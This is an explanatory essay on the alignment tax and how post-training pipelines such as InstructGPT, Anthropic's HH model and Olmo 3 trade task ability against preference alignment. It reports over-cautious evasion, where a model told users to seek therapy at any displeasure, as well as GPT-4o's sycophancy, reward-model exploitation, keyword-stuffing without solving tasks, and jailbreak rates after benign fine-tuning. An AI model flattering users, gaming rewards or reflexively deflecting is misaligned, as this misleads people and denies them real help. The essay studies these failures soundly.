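Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the new data doesn't cover, as when training on Flan 2022 lowered LLaMA's programming score in the Tülu study. When the training is meant to align the model, researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that it would give people who need a capable model a reason to choose an unaligned one.

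If the two aims really conflict, training for one will unavoidably worsen performance on the other. But if the decline comes from the choice of data or training method, developers can reduce it without giving up either aim.

### Why a score can fall

One question in DROP, a reading comprehension test that requires counting and arithmetic, gives a town's population by age and asks which age group had the second most people. The expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that has lost the ability to compare the figures may name the wrong group. Another may still have that ability but have learned to hedge, and so reply that the passage gives only percentages. A third may write "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44", which is correct but scores about 0.46 out of 1 for overlap with the expected answer, if every word counts.

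Researchers disagree about which of these losses count as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues include any drop on tasks that people may care about, whatever its cause. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the tax as forgetting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reserves the term for abilities that the model still has but no longer shows, and suggests two ways to tell these from forgotten ones. If a few solved examples or a more careful prompt restore an ability, the model hasn't forgotten it. Forgetting is the more probable explanation if the model has become much worse at predicting pretraining text. But solved examples also show the model what form of answer to give, so when they restore performance, we can't tell whether the ability was suppressed or the model was answering in the wrong format.

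An experiment by Askell and colleagues shows that an alignment tax can arise without forgetting. They compared pretrained models with and without the prompt of 14 fictional conversations that made them behave like assistants. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't erase anything the model has learned. Small models still wrote worse Python programs with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better ones. The prompt also slightly lowered accuracy at every model size on LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word. Changing the format of that test altered the scores much more than the prompt did.

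### InstructGPT's losses

InstructGPT's appendix gives benchmark scores after each stage of training. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with HellaSwag scored by accuracy, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP by F1, and translation by BLEU.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
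| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning on its own lowered the model's score by more than 20 points on zero-shot SQuAD and almost 15 on translation, but it raised the zero-shot score on RTE, an entailment dataset, from 56.3 to 70.4.

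On DROP, the supervised model scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but slightly above it with them. The model could evidently still answer such questions, so the zero-shot loss probably came from how it responded to a prompt without examples. That doesn't explain the reinforcement learning model's loss on SQuAD, where it remained 18 points behind GPT-3 even with examples. Wordy answers can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, because that test compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed endings.

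### Why pretraining text helped more than a stronger penalty

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the reinforcement learning objective. The first part is the reward with its penalty for moving away from the supervised model, averaged over responses *y* to customers' prompts *x*. The new part averages over passages *z* from GPT-3's pretraining data:

average of { r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] } + γ × average of log π(z)

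The term rewards the model for continuing to give ordinary documents a high probability. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as generated responses.

They also tried the simpler remedy of raising β, which strengthens the penalty for drifting. In tests with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 100 times its usual value and measured drift from GPT-3 itself, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With a γ of 20 or more, the same model regained its scores on both tests. The reward dropped somewhat, but labellers' ratings hardly changed.

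Mixing in pretraining text probably works better than the penalty because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts. It limits changes to the model's emails and stories, but not to how it reads an encyclopaedia passage or translates French. It also directly opposes the reward, because both act on the same responses. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing and leaves the model freer to change how it answers customers.

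The paper reports remaining losses on DROP, SQuAD and translation, although the largest model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD when given examples. On zero-shot DROP, adding pretraining text recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. Training the smallest model for twice as long lowered its DROP and SQuAD scores from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

The remedy, adding pretraining text, lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Under the standard prompt, the largest model trained by reinforcement learning alone gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the version with pretraining text and 25% for GPT-3. Web text contains many misconceptions, so training on more of it may well have brought some of them back.

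Most of InstructGPT's performance losses on public benchmarks came from the training method, since adding pretraining text during fine-tuning removed much of them while the reward model and the labellers' judgements stayed the same. The results for zero-shot DROP and TruthfulQA are less clear, and could reflect a real conflict between imitating web text and answering as labellers wanted.

### Larger models that gained

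Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their results on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models did much worse after training on human feedback. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and stayed about the same on few-shot tests, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus". They hadn't mixed in any pretraining text, and their penalty for drifting from the original model was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

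The same pattern appeared in programming. The researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them with human feedback that contained almost no code. The large models then solved modestly more HumanEval problems, but putting a couple of code examples in the prompt gave a slightly larger improvement without the feedback training. As with FLAN's sentiment results, the training may mainly have made an existing ability easier to bring out.

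Small models may have more room for both aims than they appear to. The researchers point out that they collected almost all their comparisons using 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained mostly on text of a kind that small models seldom write. Its scores for small models' responses may have been unreliable, and a small model trained on feedback about its own answers might have lost less.

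InstructGPT doesn't fit the pattern. On zero-shot SQuAD, reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered the score by 6.6 points in the smallest model, 11.2 in the 6-billion-parameter model and 20.6 in the largest, so the loss grew with size. Several differences between the two projects could explain this. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size, while Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. InstructGPT also had a supervised stage, and its largest losses were on tests where the model has to write out an answer. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the only one on which its large models didn't improve was TriviaQA, which requires a written answer.

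*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, reports that preference training still makes models lose some general knowledge and some ability to follow instructions, reason, code and do mathematics. Its method, BALIGN, trains on a selected part of the preference data. One useful selection criterion is how much an example's distinctive vocabulary differs from that of the general data used for supervised fine-tuning. The paper reports less forgetting with no loss of alignment, which again points to the data as the source of much of the conflict.

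Some developers seem to accept a small drop in benchmark scores as normal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends watching these scores during reinforcement learning and stopping when they fall by more than a chosen limit, typically 2–5% on MMLU.

### Better on new inputs, less varied

Preference training can change more than benchmark accuracy. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For instruction following, they trained the models on generated instructions and tested them on similar instructions, requests from other datasets, and prompts with several steps that build on each other. GPT-4 judged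 the answers against references.

The models trained with human feedback did better on both familiar and new inputs, and their advantage tended to grow as the test inputs became less like the training data. Preference training can therefore help a model generalise to new kinds of input. But summarising a new kind of input, such as a news article, is still a familiar task, so the result doesn't show that preference training would replace FLAN's variety of tasks.

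The same training made the outputs much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how many different word sequences they contained, how far they differed in meaning, and how often sentences from different responses contradicted each other. By the last measure, two stories about a bear count as more diverse if the bear loves the sea in one and hates it in the other. Responses to the same prompt became substantially more alike, and responses to different prompts also did on some measures, as if the model had a standard way of writing whatever the request.

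The training objective helps to explain this. The formula that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO gives the best possible model for a given reward. If two responses start out equally probable, that model produces them in the ratio

π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x) = exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β)

Suppose the reward model scores two bear stories at 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is 73%. With β = 1, the best model would also write the first story 73% of the time if these were the only two options. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, the best model would write the first story almost 500 million times as often as the second, even though more than a quarter of labellers might prefer the second. Real training stops well before this point, but it pushes the model in that direction.

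The loss of variety comes from rewarding each response separately while only weakly penalising departures from the original model. Trying to please people doesn't in itself cause it, since they may well enjoy different stories. A narrow range of outputs does little harm when a question has one right answer, but it defeats the purpose of brainstorming.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds that the loss of diversity depends on the training data as well as the algorithm. It follows 13 models from the open Olmo 3 family through their stages of training, on 15 tasks. The family's Think and Instruct lines both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but they train on different data and lose different amounts of diversity. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The study finds that the loss lies in the models' parameters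 rather than in this format, so skipping the written reasoning would not restore the diversity.

### Harmless data that weakens safety

Conversely, training an aligned model on further tasks can weaken its alignment. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on four datasets with no harmful content, covering medicine, Python, science subjects and Singaporean culture. They then asked each model 5,000 harmful questions and another 5,000 with an added jailbreak, a change to the prompt meant to get past the model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of questions that received an unsafe answer, as classified by another model.

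| Further training | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, jailbreak | Mistral, plain | Mistral, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 93.8 |
| Medicine | 15.3 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, reformatted | 4.5 | 70.3 | 37.7 | 87.6 |
| Python | 4.3 | 73.4 | 29.8 | 99.2 |
| Python, reformatted | 2.7 | 36.7 | 21.3 | 94.4 |
| Science | 3.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 98.2 |
| Science, reformatted | 1.5 | 32.2 | 12.2 | 91.4 |
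| Singaporean culture | 4.1 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 92.8 |

Training on medical answers made Llama-3 comply with almost every jailbreak. The effect on harmful questions asked without a jailbreak was smaller and varied by model. Training on science data nearly tripled Mistral's unsafe answers but slightly reduced Llama-3's.

The Singaporean dataset did little harm and sometimes helped. Li and colleagues noticed that its answers were neatly laid out with headings and lists, so they had a language model rewrite the answers in the other three datasets in that style without changing their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten answers were usually safer than those trained on the originals. The rewriting model was an aligned version of Llama, so the answers may have picked up some of its caution as well as the new layout.

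Wording mattered as well as layout. Thousands of the Singaporean answers contain phrases such as "as an AI". When the researchers gave that dataset the medical dataset's less helpful format but kept the phrases, Llama-3 answered 3.1% of plain harmful questions unsafely. When they removed the phrases too, the figure rose to 39.3%, and training the model to play another role raised it to 64.2%. Plausibly, the model had learned to refuse as part of being an AI assistant, and training it to answer as somebody else weakened the habit.

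These results show little conflict between learning medicine and refusing to help build a bomb, since the same medical content did very different amounts of damage to safety depending on how the answers were written. But developers may not find the safer version with the usual tools. The five reward models Li and colleagues tested often scored the reformatted answers lower than the originals, so a developer who selected data by those scores could end up with a less safe model.

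Adding safety examples to the training data protects more directly. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that including a small share of these examples in the data can improve refusals with little loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, models start refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

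### Better reasoning, less obedience

Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to follow the user's instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds automatically checkable constraints to mathematics problems, as IFEval does to general requests. A prompt might limit the length of the answer or require a certain keyword. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best met all the constraints in only about half of the prompts.

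Fu and colleagues found that training models on long worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, tended to make them better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Models also followed instructions less reliably as their reasoning grew longer, perhaps because more text separated the instruction from the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning helped models follow it, but made their answers less accurate.

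Part of this trade-off comes from the reward. If training gives full credit for a correct answer of any length, it doesn't teach the model to keep to a word limit. The Tülu model trained to satisfy constraints had the opposite problem. Its reward didn't cover solving the task, and it included the required keywords without calculating the flower shop's prices. Accuracy also fell when Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint, which suggests that better rewards may not remove the whole conflict, because the model still has to control its wording while solving a hard problem.

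### When the reward stops tracking preferences

Preference training can also fail to match human preferences when the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising while a more trusted "gold" score levelled off or fell.

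*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests whether a language model learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes. It splits the comparisons in half and trains a separate reward model on each half. The language model then learns from one reward model, while the other is used only to monitor progress. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used for training gave clearly higher scores, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit mistakes specific to it. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same crowdworkers and the two reward models may share some mistakes.

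For much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model:

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

Doubling the gain therefore means four times the divergence. Each further improvement takes the model further from the responses that people have actually compared.

As a remedy, the researchers collected fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers about once a week and retrained on them. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model whose training data included these newer comparisons. This indicates that much of over-optimisation comes from the data. But the loss of variety makes the remedy harder to apply, because a model that always answers the same way gives people little to compare. The researchers partly dealt with this by showing crowdworkers several versions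 of the model at once.

One of their earlier models was over-optimised and told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses to provocative prompts, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to reply well. Giving the same evasive answer scored very well and was easy to learn. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

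This failure came from a conflict between goals. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. Training on both kinds of data let a reward model learn when each goal applies, and larger models handled the conflict better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and 1.5% in the largest.

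Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a subtler failure because users may reward it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

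OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the adjustments had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

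The people who wrote the prompts also gave the ratings, so the problem wasn't that labellers misread what users wanted. Gabriel's distinction between preferences and interests explains it better. Someone who is angry with a friend may prefer a reply that takes their side, but regret acting on it a week later. Better sampling of users' immediate reactions would only measure that preference more precisely. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases, and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if users in trials appeared to like the model.

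## How the two aims became stages of later training pipelines

Ouyang and colleagues had suggested training the broadest instruction-following model on both research tasks and requests like those from their customers. Later developers used both, but rarely combined them in one dataset. They trained models in stages, each with different data and a different training signal. Over time, they moved some of the task data earlier, into pretraining, and used automatic scoring, which FLAN's developers had used only for testing, as a reward in the final stage.

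### From two stages to four

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on Ai2's open models of that name, describes instruction tuning followed by preference training as the standard early recipe for post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a released one. Developers then moved to several rounds of training, added generated data to human data, and combined training objectives.

Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) in the same order as InstructGPT, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human preferences, but ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. Meta collected over a million human comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

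Open developers had less human data and mostly used DPO instead. According to *Tulu 3*, the resulting models did well in chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval but lagged on mathematics and on IFEval's checkable constraints. Tülu 3 therefore added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer in place of a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied Tülu 3's practices to Ai2's next general model and extended this third stage.

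DeepSeek-R1 (2025) gave automatic checks a much larger role. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without any demonstrations. R1's training alternated between supervised and reinforcement learning, and used preferences only near the end. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models (2025) in a similar order, while the smaller ones learned mainly from the larger ones' outputs.

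| Model | Training after the main pretraining run |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then human rankings and reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2 | Demonstrations, then repeated rounds of human comparisons and reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A few thousand worked solutions, verifiable rewards, broad supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards combined with preference-based reward models |
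| Qwen3 (largest models) | Worked solutions, verifiable rewards, supervised fine-tuning on answers with and without written reasoning, reinforcement learning on general tasks |
| Olmo 3 | Late pretraining that includes instructions, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards combined with a model judge |

Olmo 3 is the best example of what each stage contributes, because Ai2 released its data, code and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after every stage for the two lines of models: Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers directly.

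| Stage | Data | Training signal | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion come from Flan | Next token | Task performance |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples for Think | Next token of the response | Both |
| Preference training | 200,000 prompts for Think, each with a strong and a weak model's answer | DPO loss | Task performance in Think, both in Instruct |
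| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct | Programs check mathematics, code and constraints; a language model judges chat | Task performance and obeying constraints, with chat quality as a further goal |

Training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days, including nine days of post-training, some of which went to repeated runs to choose settings. InstructGPT's supervised and reinforcement learning stages used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3. Days and computation are different measures, but the difference is large enough to suggest that post-training now takes up a larger share of training.

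### Where the task collections went

Models trained on FLAN and its successors did poorly in open-ended chat, but some later pipelines still used these collections. Llama 2's developers began with public instruction data of this kind, then set aside millions of examples in favour of 27,540 that they had commissioned. In Tülu 3's published supervised dataset, however, about 90,000 of the roughly 940,000 prompts come from FLAN.

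FLAN data also appear in the midtraining of the Olmo models, a late phase of pretraining in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, carefully chosen mixture. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture contains 5.0 billion tokens of Flan, the same selection as in OLMo 2, and 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's supervised data. The original FLAN model was trained on about 246 million tokens in its entire instruction tuning, so Olmo 3 is trained on about 20 times as much Flan data before its own instruction-tuning stage begins.

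Ettinger and colleagues chose such sources through small trials. In a standard trial, they trained one model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion from the web, and compared it with another trained on 10 billion tokens from the web alone. Adding Flan improved question answering. In a larger test, they removed all instruction data and all examples of written reasoning from a trial mixture, keeping its total size the same. The average score on tests of the base model fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and the mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. Because they removed both kinds of data together, the test doesn't separate their effects, but the drop in mathematics probably owes more to the loss of the reasoning examples than to the loss of Flan.

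Task collections can put benchmark material into training data, because their developers built them from the same datasets that researchers use as benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues found that much of the benchmark material in their midtraining data came from existing datasets such as Flan, sometimes as complete validation or test sets wrapped in templates. They removed over 60,000 training examples of the reading comprehension dataset DROP from Flan and other sources, and scores on DROP and SQuAD then fell substantially. Memorised answers may have raised the earlier scores, or the model may have lost practice at that kind of question. The school mathematics test GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after the copies were removed, perhaps because their format didn't match the test's.

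This changes what "unseen task" can mean. Wei and colleagues could leave entailment out of instruction tuning and assume that their base model had never been trained on it in that form. A researcher repeating their experiment on Olmo 3 would have to start from a checkpoint saved before midtraining. Ai2 has released that checkpoint, but most developers don't release one.

Instruction data in pretraining can also teach a model the wrong format. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues kept the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The base model then put those markers in its answers, which the scoring program couldn't read, so the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. The final mixture separates the turns with blank lines.

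FLAN appears again in the preference stage, where it supplies 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts for Think. Only its questions are used, because two language models write new answers to them. These prompts came mostly from the supervised dataset for Instruct, so FLAN was presumably part of that dataset too. The supervised dataset for Think doesn't list it.

### Demonstrations without demonstrators

Labellers wrote the responses for InstructGPT's supervised stage. Other language models wrote most of the responses for Think, chiefly DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. Programs then tested many of these responses, for example by running code or checking that an answer met its constraints.

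About 42% of the 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter Think model are mathematics and science, 30% are programming, and 20% are chat or constraint prompts. Ordinary conversations from the WildChat and OpenAssistant collections make up only 4%. InstructGPT's customers, by contrast, mostly asked for open-ended writing and ideas.

Ettinger and colleagues trained an earlier Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then added as many as 100,000 examples from one source at a time to see what each source contributed.

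| Added to the reasoning examples | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| WildChat and OpenAssistant | 74.0 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| Constraint prompts | 74.5 | 70.4 | 34.2 |
| Verified solutions from SYNTHETIC-2 | 82.0 | 53.4 | 26.9 |

On each test, the source that most resembled it gave the best score, as in the earlier comparisons of instruction datasets. Some sources also helped on tests they did not resemble. Constraint prompts raised the AlpacaEval score by 15 points, and verified solutions raised the IFEval score by almost 18, but the conversations did not improve mathematics performance. The gains probably arose because a model tuned only on long mathematical solutions has had so little training on other requests that almost any added data helps.

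### Preference training without preferences

Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training, which they regarded as a way to align a model with human values rather than make it more capable. Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve capability. For each prompt, they took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. They labelled the larger model's answer as preferred without having a person or judge model compare the two.

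This method, called delta learning, relies more on the difference in quality between the answers than on how good the better one is. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and constraints.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (source of preferred answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (source of rejected answers) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised checkpoint | 70.3 |
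| The same, after imitating the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training Olmo to imitate a much stronger model's answers made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than those Olmo had already learned from. Training it to prefer the same answers to bad ones improved its performance, with gains of 4.7 to 7.5 points on the two sets of competition mathematics. However, its score on IFEval, which measures how often a model obeys explicit constraints, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

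DPO uses the same loss whether a labeller preferred one answer or a developer knew that a better model had written it. The term "preference training" described both the method and the purpose in InstructGPT, but it describes mainly the method in Olmo 3 Think.

The preference data for Instruct come closer to the original purpose of matching human preferences. They add pairs judged by a language model, multi-turn conversations, and pairs chosen to encourage shorter answers.

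### How a verifiable reward works

The last stage rewards answers that pass a check. Suppose a museum sells 40 adult tickets at $6 and 25 child tickets at $4, and the model has to find the total revenue. The model writes eight solutions, and three end in $340, the correct total. A verifier compares each final answer with the reference answer, allowing for differences in notation, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

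Olmo 3's algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each reward with the average for the group. For response *y*_i among *G* responses to prompt *x*, the advantage is

A_i = r(x, y_i) − [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_G)] / G

The average is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. There is a limit on how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the software discards the group. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the developers also removed problems that it already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

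The original GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This raises a correct solution's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only from 0.5 to 1 if four are correct. The division therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Ettinger and colleagues left it out to avoid this.

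A verifiable reward, unlike a supervised loss, credits every solution that reaches $340, whatever its wording. It also credits a lucky guess, because the check covers only the final answer.

To check code, a program runs a set of tests. For prompts that set constraints, the reward is 1 only if the response meets all of them, so a thank-you note that must contain no commas gets a reward of 0 if it has one. Chat has no such check, so Qwen3 32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. "Verifiable rewards" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this stage, since about 29% of the prompts for Instruct come from the chat category.

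Unlike InstructGPT's developers, Ettinger and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They report that leaving it out caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. The penalty is less necessary for mathematics because a program that compares final answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. This reasoning doesn't apply to the chat prompts, where the reward still comes from a model's rating of the response.

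### What each stage changed

These scores are for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. PopQA tests factual recall, and AIME is a mathematics competition. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length, but a language model judges the answers, so the score is at best a proxy for human ratings.

| Test | Supervised | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
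| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The stages don't correspond one-to-one with the two aims. Preference training produced the largest gain in chat, 27.5 points, but it also added 12 points on MATH and 13 on BIG-Bench Hard. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the AIME score but lowered the AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points. That drop is far too large to be noise, since repeated runs of AlpacaEval varied by a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

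Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the columns don't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved alone. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Think model. On the same ten benchmarks, the supervised model averaged 70.1. Preference training alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and both together to 74.1. The combined gain of 4.0 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 4.4, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. These were single runs, and the average includes no chat test.

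### Do the gains reach tasks without a checker?

Verifiable rewards revive part of the older aim. FLAN's developers used research datasets because a program could score the model's answers against reference answers, and reinforcement learning now uses such scores to train the model. But FLAN's developers wanted the model to perform well on kinds of task it had not been trained on. Olmo 3 is trained intensively on mathematics, programming and following constraints, and its largest gains are on tests of those skills.

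IFBench most resembles FLAN's test because its constraint types do not appear in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues showed how far the gains could go by extending the 32-billion-parameter Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. They released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | Supervised | After preference training | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
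| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The score on unfamiliar constraints doubled between preference training and the end of the longer run. Performance on logic puzzles also improved, though the training mixture has no verifier specifically for them (the mathematics data contain some puzzles of other kinds). The gains therefore extend to new tasks, at least those with a definite answer.

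By contrast, chat performance fell. By the end of the longer run, the model had lost all of the AlpacaEval gain from preference training, even though a model judge was still rewarding chat answers. The judge's scoring may differ from AlpacaEval's, or the other rewards may have outweighed the judge's. The smaller Think model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1, so the loss isn't inevitable.

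When Ettinger and colleagues rewarded a model only for meeting constraints, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on all the subjects together reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned lower rewards during training than the single-subject runs, but did as well or better on the benchmarks afterwards. The extra reward in the single-subject runs evidently came partly from over-optimisation.

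Even on mathematics, a gain from verifiable rewards can be hard to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. This can happen when the model has already seen the test during midtraining, so that reinforcement learning gets it to recall that material instead of teaching it to solve problems. Partly to study this, they released a separate set of models, RL-Zero, which go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on problems that don't overlap with the pretraining or midtraining data.

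### From human judges to principles and rubrics

The preference aim also changed, because people now make fewer of the judgements. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, several models answered each prompt and a language model judged the answers, which researchers call AI feedback. Developers still have to give that model the criteria for judging.

Anthropic had proposed one way to do this in December 2022, with a method called Constitutional AI. Its developers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, and used them in two stages:

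1. A model that is helpful but not trained to be harmless answers a dangerous request. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

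In the original experiments, people still compared answers for helpfulness, and AI feedback replaced them only for harmlessness. When someone asks for help building a bomb, for example, the AI judge uses the principle to decide which answer is better, so the developers no longer need a labeller to read the answers.

Written principles make the criteria easier to inspect. InstructGPT's labellers also had written guidelines, but their rankings didn't record why they preferred one answer to another. A written principle shows what the AI judge was supposed to consider, but not whether it applied the principle correctly. There is also the question of whose principles to use. In Coyne's terms, the AI judge extends the designers' judgement, and it can't represent a wider public unless the public helps write the principles.

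A rubric goes further and gives each request its own list of criteria. If *c*_k is 1 when the response meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*_k is the weight of that criterion, a simple rubric reward is

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k c_k / Σ_k w_k

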